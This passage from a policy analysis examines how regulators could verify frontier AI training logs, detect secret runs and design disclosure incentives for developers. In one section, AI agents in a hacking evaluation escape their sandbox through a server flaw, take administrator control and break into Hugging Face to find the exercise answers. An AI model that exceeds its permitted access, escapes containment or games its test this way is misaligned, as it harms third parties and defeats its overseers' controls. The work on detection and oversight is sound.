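If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 50 checks have a 39 per cent chance of catching the developer, and 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance. In the earlier example, the $1.2 billion fine deterred Calder once p, the chance of being caught, passed 26 per cent, which takes only 30 checks. When the penalty is large, an inspector therefore needs far fewer checks to deter a developer than to be nearly sure of catching it.

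The checks take longer if the segments are longer. If Calder's ninety-day run is divided into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes, 300 checks repeat 3 per cent of the run and would occupy all 50,000 of its chips for 2.7 days. Thirty checks would take about six and a half hours. Making the segments a tenth as long would cut these times to a tenth, but Calder would have to save ten times as many checkpoints, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes.

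Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tried to solve the storage problem by drawing segments to check after each pass through the data, so the developer could delete the rest. In their tests, this needed 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint. But it also created a loophole, because once the inspector has announced the last of a fixed number of draws, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones.

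The experiments are a useful test of the formula, although the models had at most about 500,000 weights, far fewer than any frontier model. With ten checks per run, the formula predicts that at most 35 per cent of runs will pass if a tenth of their training is faked. Between 31 and 49 per cent passed, depending on the type of model. When half the training was faked, none passed. Most of the excess over 35 per cent was due to chance in which segments the inspector drew, but one run passed because the inspector drew a segment that was 70 per cent genuine and the tolerance was too loose to reject it. Statistical checks on the developer's own reports of how training went were no better than chance at distinguishing fabricated runs from honest ones.

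False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest developer may be penalised too. In the same experiments, the full procedure rejected no honest runs for two types of model, but 4.4 per cent of them for the third, an image classifier. If Calder faced a 4.4 per cent chance of the same $1.2 billion loss even when it was honest, the chance of catching it when it was dishonest would have to rise from 26 to about 30 per cent to deter it.

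Small changes are much harder to detect. By the same formula, 300 checks have only a 3 per cent chance of catching someone who tampers with one segment in 10,000, for example to plant a hidden instruction in the model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests also miss small additions of data. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a developer that invents a large part of its training history, but will probably miss a single dangerous step.

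### What a verified log leaves out

The previous two subsections cover only a run that Calder has declared. Calder could keep a perfect log of that run and carry out another in secret.

Shavit proposes detecting secret runs with software built into each chip, which would save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match every fingerprint to a declared run. Large runs need many chips, so the sample can be small. Suppose Calder secretly used a fifth of its chips for a month. About 95 per cent of those chips would have saved at least one fingerprint, and inspectors who examined 11 of Calder's chips at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding one with a fingerprint from the secret run. Shavit estimates that for a company with 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections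 a year would give the same chance of catching any run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the American legal threshold. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an accounting method for the same purpose. A developer would prove what each recorded job was and show that these jobs together used the full capacity of its data centres, leaving none for unrecorded jobs.

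Both methods fail if the developer has chips that the inspector doesn't know about. Shavit proposes that governments track chips from the factory onwards, but concedes that companies already own hundreds of thousands of chips that lack the necessary security features. Inspectors would still be unable to detect secret runs small enough for those chips.

These systems are also not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) described statistical checks on reruns and proofs based on secure hardware as promising but not yet available at the scale of frontier training. Recent prototypes are more limited. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed records that outsiders can check, but only for models that classify or predict from tables and images.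 *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets a customer choose steps of a fine-tuning job for secure hardware to repeat.

Reinforcement learning is a more basic obstacle. The first step of the procedure requires Calder to fix its data in advance, but here the model generates much of the data through its own attempts. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend early commitments to it. If Calder's model learned to break into networks during that phase, a regulator would lack the strongest protection against a forged log for the part of the run it would most want to examine.

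An investigator needs test transcripts and internal messages to judge whether Calder's staff understood the day-41 result and whether the safeguards they built were good enough. Even a perfect log of the computation would not settle either question. Fingerprints can show that nobody altered the transcripts and messages after a certain date, but rerunning the training cannot show that they were truthful or complete to begin with.

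### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

Calder usually knows about a breach before any inspector does. Kaplow and Shavell studied when a regulator benefits from offering a lower penalty to those who come forward. In their model, someone who stays silent faces a sanction s with probability p, and someone who confesses pays a reduced sanction r for certain. A person who cares only about the average outcome confesses if r is no greater than p × s. Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting r equal to p × s. Those who break the rule then pay the same on average as they would without the offer, so the offer doesn't encourage breaches.

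If p is 30 per cent and the full fine is $1.2 billion, staying silent about a breach costs Calder $360 million on average. Reducing the fine to $350 million for developers that confess would persuade Calder to report a breach. It would still deter the breach, because Calder gains only $308 million from skipping the safeguards. A reduced fine of $100 million would not deter it, because Calder could skip the safeguards, confess, pay the fine and keep $208 million.

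The regulator gains because it need not investigate companies that have confessed. If 20 of 100 companies break a rule and all 20 confess, a regulator that inspects 30 per cent of the rest carries out 24 inspections instead of 30. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one. The offer can't replace inspections, because no company would pay anything to confess if it had no chance of being inspected.

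The saving would be small for AI, because the strictest duties may cover about five companies. Early warning is probably worth more, because a regulator that hears about a dangerous model in the first week can still act on it. The basic model does not include this benefit.

Confessing can bring losses besides the fine. Suppose discovery would cost Calder the $1.2 billion fine and another $800 million in lost customers and lawsuits. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, silence costs $600 million on average. If the regulator publishes Calder's confession and the customers leave, Calder loses $800 million even with no fine, so it stays silent. If the regulator keeps the report confidential, Calder would confess for any fine up to $600 million. This is an argument for confidential reporting, as in California, but it means customers go on using a model without knowing that its developer has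 admitted a breach.

A developer that hides a reportable incident in California commits a second breach. Other American laws also penalise failure to report. Kaplow and Shavell cite federal sentencing guidelines that treat organisations more harshly if they fail to report their offences, and a pollution statute that penalises failure to report a release of hazardous substances separately from the release itself. But a second fine of $1 million would hardly change Calder's calculation. When fines are that low, a discount for confessing is worth almost nothing to a developer.

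### Detection in a race between developers

So far the gain from skipping safeguards has been a fixed sum. In a race, the gain depends on what rivals do, and the winner may take a prize much larger than a month's sales. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race, in which others may discover that a developer is working unsafely.

In one model, two developers race over a number of rounds. A safe developer pays 1 every round. An unsafe one pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast, but runs some risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The two split product income of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the race wins 10,000. A developer found to be unsafe loses its product income for that round but stays in the race. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

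In a short race of 100 rounds, detection hardly matters. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one earns prize money worth 150 for every round it works, and at most 2.4 a round from products. Discovery in every single round would therefore take away less than 2 per cent of its income. Only the risk of disaster can make safe work pay. To see how large that risk must be, count only the prize, set its value per round to 1, and let a developer meet safe and unsafe rivals equally often. A safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. With speed v and disaster risk d, an unsafe developer earns (1 − d)v against a safe rival and (1 − d)v/2 against an unsafe one. Safe work earns more if

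1/2 > (1 − d) × 3v/2, and therefore d > 1 − 1/(3v).

At a speed of 1.5, the risk of disaster must exceed 78 per cent before developers choose to work safely. Between 33 and 78 per cent, competition drives both developers to unsafe work, even though both would be better off if both were safe. Han and colleagues find that this range grows as more developers join, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the others.

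In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only about 0.01 per round, so product income determines the developer's choice. If there is no risk of disaster, these payoffs favour safe work once the chance of unsafe work being discovered in each round exceeds about 49 per cent. This threshold falls to about 25 per cent when the risk of disaster is 40 per cent, and to about 5 per cent when the risk is 60 per cent. Detection therefore changes developers' behaviour most when they expect to earn income from their products for a long time and already have some fear of an accident.

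Han and colleagues also conclude that in long races with little risk of disaster, more monitoring can lower social welfare. Two unmonitored, unsafe developers earn 2 each per round, and two safe ones earn 1 each after paying for safety, so monitoring that makes both safe halves their income. But the model measures welfare as the developers' average income. An extension spreads the damage from a disaster across everyone in the race, but still leaves out the effects on people outside it. The result is a fair warning that needless precautions can reduce developers' income, but it doesn't show that the public would be better off with less monitoring.

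Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race with up to about a thousand developers linked in networks. Unsafe work became rarer in both short and long races when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. The network made almost no difference when every developer had the same number of competitors. Frontier developers are few and nearly all compete with one another, so their network probably does little to reduce unsafe work.

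These models are simple, and nobody has tested them against data on real developers. Their main result still follows from the deterrence condition. In a short race, G includes the prize, which discovery does not reduce. Han and colleagues tried a harsher penalty that took away a developer's product income in all later rounds as well, and the outcome of short races did not change.

A penalty that took away the prize would instead have the same effect on an unsafe developer as a disaster. With no other risk and a speed of 1.5, working safely would be the better choice once the chance of losing the prize to a penalty passed 78 per cent, or about 59 per cent if the prize then went to the rival. Of the American measures, the FRONTIER Act's suspension power comes closest to such a penalty, but it covers only imminent catastrophic risks, so a developer that had only skipped four weeks of safeguards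 could expect to stay in the race.

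## When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A penalty for ignoring the day-41 result matters only if Calder has run the test. If the law requires developers to disclose test results but doesn't require them to test, they may prefer not to run the tests.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), only a disclosure mandate can keep a seller from testing its product and disclosing the results. They called this paradoxical.

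Suppose one new model in five is hazardous. Buyers pay 100 for a model they know is safe, 40 for one they know is hazardous, and 88 for one they know nobody has tested, which is the average at those odds. A test costs 3 and always gives the right answer.

If the law requires developers to publish every test result, buyers know that Calder ran no test when it publishes nothing, so they pay 88. If Calder does test, it receives 100 four times out of five and 40 otherwise, which also averages 88. But the test costs 3, which leaves Calder with 85 on average, so it does better not to test.

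If developers have no duty to publish, and buyers at first pay 88 for any model without a published result, a developer can test, sell a safe model for 100, and hide a bad result and still get 88. It averages 94.6 after the cost of the test, so every developer tests. But then every developer that publishes nothing is hiding a hazard, so unravelling lowers the price of a model without a published result to 40. A developer that skips the test now gets 40, while one that tests averages 85 after the cost of the test, so all of them keep testing.

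Developers average 85 in this case and 88 under the mandate. They might therefore welcome a disclosure law that leaves testing optional.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) made the model more realistic by letting the cost of a test differ between firms. Suppose that five of ten developers can test for 3 and the other five would have to pay 20. With voluntary disclosure, the first five test. Typically, four find that their models are safe and publish the results, while one finds a hazard and stays silent. Buyers can't distinguish that developer from the five that didn't test, so they value all six models at their average, 80. They overpay for the hazardous model by 40 and undervalue each untested one by 8. At that price, a test is worth 16 to a developer, so those that would have to pay 20 don't test.

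With mandatory disclosure, none of the ten developers would test. Buyers would no longer overpay one developer that knew its model was hazardous, but nobody would have confirmed that any model was safe. About two developers would be selling hazardous models without knowing it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

They also find that a disclosure mandate reduces testing but doesn't end it. A firm that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price, so it will still test if the test is cheap enough. When demand is linear, however, the information is worth only half as much to the firm as to society, so firms test too little.

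Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separates information that can raise the value of what is sold from information that only reveals that value sooner. If a test changes the price of Calder's model but nobody acts differently, society gains nothing from the 3 spent on it. Shavell finds that voluntary disclosure leads to too much of this spending, and favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. The argument is weaker for a test of whether a model can break into networks, because its developer can respond to the result by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market.

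Liability could also remove the problem. If firms had to compensate customers for all harm, however careful they had been, buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model would not need to know the risk, and the two disclosure rules would have the same effect. But a frontier developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Liability only for carelessness would leave the model's results unchanged, because firms in it take due care and so owe nothing.

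### Why developers test anyway

The example leaves out repairs, but in practice a developer that finds a hazard can often fix it. If a repair costs Calder 10 and makes the model worth 100, testing brings in 95 on average even under the mandate, compared with 88 for not testing. Testing remains more profitable than not testing as long as the repair costs less than 45.

Even without a test, customers or attackers may discover a hazard. Suppose there is an even chance that they do so after a hazardous model is released, and that the discovery costs Calder money that an earlier test would have saved. Testing pays if that loss exceeds 30.

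Developers also need many of the same tests to build and sell their products. Computer security customers want models with hacking skill, for example, and engineers use scores on hacking tests to decide what to train next. The incentive not to look for faults is probably strongest when a test has little commercial use and may reveal faults that are expensive to fix, such as a test of whether a model deceives the software that monitors it. The incentive also applies to searching records that a developer already holds. Calder could run every test in its plan and still decide not to search old transcripts for signs of deception.

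California's SB 53 has not stopped developers from testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI was running hacking evaluations in the summer of 2026, months after the law took effect. But SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and caps fines at $1 million, so developers' continued testing is weak evidence of how they would respond under a law where a bad result had much more serious consequences for them.

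### Duties that begin with knowledge

Several of California's duties depend on what a developer has found out. A developer that does not assess the risks of internal use, for example, has nothing to summarise for Cal OES, the state's emergency office. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that such a duty rewards companies for skipping risk assessments, or doing them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessments.

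The safety framework partly closes this gap because it must cover extensive internal use, but the developer writes the framework and can promise only a brief assessment.

The deadline for reporting an incident also depends on what the developer knows, since California's fifteen days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. A company that investigates an odd alert slowly may therefore have a later deadline. The ban on misleading statements has a similar weakness. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators amended it to exempt a developer's good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Calder's staff never ran the hacking test, they could say in good faith that they knew of no such danger, though a court might find it unreasonable to say so without checking.

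### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, able to run programs and take many steps on their own, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some escaped through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises.

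OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates in this table. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages through Artifactory and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
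| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Artifactory fails under heavy use by agents | OpenAI finds that agents had taken administrator control, repairs the server and resumes hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI has not connected its agents with the attack |
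| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice of the breach | Hugging Face knows that an AI agent system attacked it, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI asks whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Both companies learn that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role | The public knows |

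Responders at OpenAI had found the message board in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents were not aware of the board or its importance. If a legal deadline starts at discovery, the law would have to specify whose knowledge counts. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Nothing in its account suggests that staff ignored those signals to avoid a legal duty, but a reporting duty that begins only at discovery would have given them no extra reason to pursue the June alert.

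OpenAI announced its role a day after finding the link. This is weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news, because OpenAI's role would probably have become known anyway. Hugging Face had already made the breach public and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The public learned of the earlier trouble, from May and June, only after the attack became known.

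It is unclear whether any state law would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Only California's was in force, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. California's legislators narrowed some of these categories while considering SB 53, according to the Assembly committee. The intrusion injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

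Each condition is open to argument. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena note that they may simply have used every available means to solve the exercise, and early public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide this. The condition about evaluations is easier to meet, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the risk condition the hardest to meet, since the financial harm was limited and far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI's later report offers a better argument that this condition was met, because it calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

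California's emergency office has taken the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Developers will probably follow the office's reading unless a court rejects it.

The state might not have learned much from a report in any case. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Those details would not show how hard it was to escape the test environment, or whether the company had seen warnings. The fuller account came from OpenAI and two outside research groups. OpenAI asked those groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

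### Rules that make testing worthwhile

A legislator who wants developers to look for hazards can increase what they gain by testing or what they lose by not testing. The table applies several rules to the original example, in which the developer cannot repair a hazard.

| Rule | Average if the developer tests | Average if it does not | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish any result; testing is optional | 85 | 88 | Does not test |
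| Test and publish the result | 85 | Illegal | Tests as cheaply as the law allows |
| Publish any result and keep logs; even chance of a penalty of 60 for a hazard the developer could have found | 85 | 82 | Tests |
| Report any result to a regulator in confidence; publishing is optional | 85 | 40 | Tests |
| Prove the model safe before release | 77 | 0 | Tests |

OpenAI has asked for something close to a duty to test. In August it proposed an amendment to SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Under such a rule, a developer could no longer avoid finding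 problems by not monitoring at all, but it could still monitor poorly.

The example shows why a developer might do that. Suppose Calder may choose an easier test, which costs 1 and misses half of all hazards. Buyers who know this pay about 93 for a model that passes. Calder still receives 88 on average, and after paying for the test it keeps 87, compared with 85 under the harder test. If buyers judge the odds correctly, the average price is 88 however good the test is, so Calder picks the cheapest test the law permits. *Test Design*, a paper on sellers who choose what information to provide, similarly finds that simple pass-or-fail tests tend to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for passing.

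Legislators would then have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require disclosure, but they doubt that regulators know enough. They give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI evaluation that legislators require this year may miss what next year's models can do.

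A law could remove ignorance as a defence by requiring Calder to keep its transcripts and security alerts, and penalising it for hazards that a reasonable search of them would have revealed. In the example, if an investigator has an even chance of finding the oversight, a penalty above 30 makes testing the better choice. This works only if the logs contain signs of the hazard. OpenAI's reconstruction of events back to early May suggests that such signs can survive. OpenAI had preserved the compromised server's storage, and it later searched millions of records of its models' work for similar behaviour.

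Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Logs would make that easier. But an investigator who knows how an incident ended and searches millions of transcripts will find warnings that careful staff could have missed. If courts punished every such miss, developers would spend heavily on defensive reviews, so the law would have to specify how thorough a search is required.

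Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or pilots with another recent violation. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, receives the reports and removes the names before sharing them.

Earlier experience suggests that people report more when they are protected. In 1968 the FAA promised immunity to people who reported near-collisions, and the number of reports rose sharply, then fell after the agency withdrew the promise a few years later. The present system dates from 1976 and has collected about two million reports. These numbers cannot show how many accidents the system prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

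The bargain would transfer only partly to AI. Pilots usually notice their mistakes in flight, so the FAA has to persuade them only to report, whereas AI developers must also be persuaded to test. Protection from fines also wouldn't prevent Calder's main loss in the example, because buyers who learned of the hazard would still pay only 40. Confidential reporting would help more, because if Calder has to tell only the regulator about a bad result, it has the same reason to test as under voluntary disclosure. The regulator would learn about hazards that buyers don't know about, and customers would depend on it to act.

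Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem. There are so few frontier developers that this may not hide which company reported. The approach could work better for individual employees. OpenAI's on-call staff in June resembled pilots more closely than the company did, and with a confidential channel for reporting near misses, they might have told someone outside the company before July what they had seen.

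**Proof of safety before release.** None of the three state laws requires a developer to prove that its model is safe before selling it. If one did, an untested model would earn nothing, so the developer in the example would test even if the test cost almost 80. Makers of new medicines already face a similar requirement.

Delay is the obvious drawback. If a review took 13 weeks and put a tenth of Calder's revenue for that period at risk, Calder could lose about $1 billion. The loss would be smaller if rivals also had to wait. A delay could also hold back useful models. Hugging Face, for example, detected and analysed an intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

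Capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, is harder to prevent. An agency judging frontier models would depend on developers for expertise, and might adopt whatever standard the largest of them already meet. The cost of proving safety could also keep out new competitors. Exempting small developers would lower that barrier but would not reduce large companies' influence over the standard.

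A check before release would also have come too late for Hugging Face. OpenAI says that an internal research model it never intended to release drove most of the attack, which happened during the sort of test developers use to show what a model can do. A regulator could require approval before such tests, but it would need some results to decide. It would probably have to approve tests in stages, as drug regulators do with clinical trials, allowing riskier tests only after developers had shown that their containment held in safer ones.

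## How effort and risk move to what is not observed

Suppose a law makes Calder test its models for hacking skill and publish the results. Calder can staff the tests by taking people from safety work that no outsider sees. It can also move risk to things the law doesn't cover, such as models it never releases.

### Measured and unmeasured safety work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills on the test.

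Calder's managers face a similar choice. Suppose the safety team has 100 staff-weeks before a release. It can spend them on hacking tests, whose results Calder must publish, or on tests for signs that the model deceives its monitoring software, whose results Calder may keep private. In either task, the number of faults the team finds equals the square root of the weeks it spends on that task, so the early weeks are the most productive.

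If Calder values both kinds of fault equally, it spends 50 weeks on each task. But if customers respond to published results, finding and fixing a hacking fault becomes worth more to Calder. When fixing a hacking fault is worth r times as much as fixing a deception fault, Calder does best to spend r² weeks on hacking for every week on deception.

| Value of a hacking fault relative to a deception fault | Weeks on hacking | Weeks on deception | Faults found in total |
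|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Double | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Triple | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |

Calder might also respond to the publicity by hiring. With hacking faults worth double, a team with 111 staff-weeks would find as many faults as before, and a bigger team would find more. But the 111-week team would still spend only 22 staff-weeks on deception, less than half the original number.

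In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and careless work is worthless. If an hour on either task takes the same effort, any bonus for punctuality will lead the builder to put no effort into care, so the homeowner does better to pay a fixed fee.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for time. If Calder's staff can look for hacking and deception in the same transcripts, work on one makes the other easier, and rewarding the published test could increase effort on both.

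A legislator can't abolish the bonus for a good hacking score, because customers provide it. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Calder could set up a separate deception team and bar the hacking team from borrowing its staff or computing power. A law could require this separation and make Calder report the deception team's budget to a regulator. None of the American laws currently requires such figures. A budget is a crude measure, since a team can spend it badly, but the regulator would at least see a shift from 50 weeks to 20.

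### Watching decisions and watching results

Outsiders can observe what a developer's staff decide, how their decisions turn out, or both. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) showed that observing the decisions can do harm when staff want to look competent.

In Prat's numerical example, applied to Calder, half of the odd results in a training run are real faults and half are measurement errors, and Calder's safety lead must classify each one. Half of all safety leads are skilled. A skilled lead always recognises a real fault but can only guess when the result is a measurement error. An unskilled lead always guesses.

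If outsiders learn only whether the lead was right, she does best to say what she believes, and she is right five times out of eight. If they also learn what she said, she has a reason to call every odd result a fault. Skilled leads never miss a real fault, so a lead who dismisses a real fault proves that she is unskilled, but outsiders learn nothing about her from a false alarm. Once every lead calls every odd result a fault, only half of their answers are right, and outsiders can no longer tell who is skilled.

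In this version the lead raises too many alarms, which a cautious regulator might not mind. But if skilled leads were instead the ones who always recognised measurement errors, every lead would dismiss real faults too. Prat's model predicts that people will conform to whatever outsiders expect of a competent person. In a training run, that could mean running the same tests as every other developer instead of pursuing an odd result that only Calder's staff have noticed.

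In Prat's example, the harm disappears if skilled leads mistake a measurement error for a fault no more than a quarter of the time. Outsiders then gain from seeing decisions as well as results, because leads still say what they believe and outsiders learn more about each lead's ability.

Prat cites a 1992 study as suggestive evidence. It found that American pension funds earned lower returns on their shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund managers explain their strategy to professional investors, whereas mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The finding fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

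*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that watching the results of decisions can make those decisions worse when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an odd result is a real fault, and that missing a fault does 50 times as much harm as a needless halt. Calder should halt, but a lead who wants to be proved right will carry on, because nine times out of ten there is no fault. When the risk is catastrophic, missing a fault also does far more harm than a needless halt, so it would be a mistake to judge safety staff by how often they turn out to be right.

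A training log mostly shows the staff's decisions, including which tests they ran, how they interpreted the results, and whether they halted training. A release report mostly shows test results and briefly describes the steps the developer took. Neither shows whether the model later causes harm, which outsiders learn from incident reports, if at all. This matters because, in Prat's model, only fear of visible failure stops people from conforming. Someone who reads a log during training can see the decisions long before anyone knows whether they were right.

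Prat's remedy is to reveal decisions only once people can see the consequences. Sweden, for example, gives citizens no right to documents about a public decision until officials have carried it out. Calder could similarly send fingerprints of its log to a regulator during the run and hand over the log itself after an incident or a fixed period.

But the expert in Prat's model gains only a better reputation from a bad decision, while Calder makes $308 million by skipping four weeks of safeguards. A regulator who can never read the log cannot deter Calder from skipping them. Sealing the log until a later date preserves the evidence, though an inspector who suspects a serious danger would need the power to open it early.

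### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Publishing death rates has had measurable effects on heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about a patient that no database contains. A surgeon could therefore improve their published rate by avoiding patients who were more likely to die than their records indicated.

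Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to compare changes in the two states after publication with changes elsewhere. They followed everyone who had a bypass and about 1.77 million heart attack patients. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but publication could hardly affect who arrived at hospital with a heart attack, because a heart attack is an emergency.

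Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became roughly 4 to 5 per cent less ill relative to those in other states, measured by their hospital care in the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become less ill. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from 13.1 per cent, and all of the increase was among healthier patients.

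Sicker patients did worse. They received fewer angioplasties, the main alternative to a bypass, and their readmissions with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 percentage points in one of two estimates, while the other showed no clear change. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4 per cent.

Publication also had a benefit, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run. Their data cover two states and at most four years after publication, and their estimates assume that no other change in those states explains the difference. The shift towards healthier patients remained when they compared the two states with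 only three neighbouring states.

Dranove and colleagues cite much more favourable studies of New York, by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998), which found dramatic improvements in the quality of care. They object that such studies looked only at patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery falls even if the quality of surgery doesn't improve.

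The two effects can occur together. The blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (Healthcare Economist, 2012) reports that Chen and Meinecke (2012) found both better quality and patient selection when report cards were public. The post infers that report cards have neither effect unless the public sees them. If that also holds for AI, confidential reports to a regulator would reduce both the temptation to look good and the pressure to improve.

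AI developers choose which models to release, much as surgeons choose their patients. A report on released models alone could therefore show improving safety while a company keeps its most hazardous models internal. Dranove and colleagues avoided this selection problem by counting everyone at risk, whether or not they had surgery. A comparable AI report would cover every model above a certain size that a company has trained, including those it abandoned or kept for its own use.

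### Tuning a model to known tests

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. A developer can similarly inflate a model's score without intending to cheat, if the test questions are in the training data or its engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

Suppose Calder's model helps with 40 per cent of dangerous hacking requests, and the standard test uses 200 publicly known requests. Calder could train the model to refuse those 200 and publish a perfect score. Some of that training would probably carry over to other requests, but the score would not show how much.

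Outsiders can seldom check for this overlap, because none of the companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed it. As a result, nobody outside the companies can estimate how common the problem is, though poor disclosure isn't evidence of cheating.

An outside evaluator could remove most of the incentive by writing new requests after Calder has fixed the weights. With 100 new requests, the evaluator could usually estimate the model's true rate of 40 per cent to within about 10 points, which is more than enough to show that a perfect score is misleading. The evaluator would have to keep the requests secret and replace them after each use. New requests would not help if the model recognised the test and behaved differently, so the evaluator should also examine a sample of the model's ordinary work.

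### Staying under a computing threshold

The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which gives a developer a reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25. Calder's ninety-day run would use about 1.56 × 10^26, so to stay under the threshold Calder would have to stop on day 57 and give up more than a third of its training. It could instead train two specialised models, each with half the computation, and sell them as one product.

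Calder probably wouldn't do either to escape California's duties, because weaker models would cost it far more than paperwork and a possible $1 million fine. A company that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations would be more tempted, because it could escape by cutting its run by 5 per cent. Every company would be more tempted if the duties became more burdensome, for example if they included a long review before release.

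It is hard to tell whether any developer has already done this, because none of the largest developers in the 2025 index disclosed how much computing power its final training run used. Even a cluster of models just below the threshold would be weak evidence, because developers also choose the size of a run to suit their chips and budgets.

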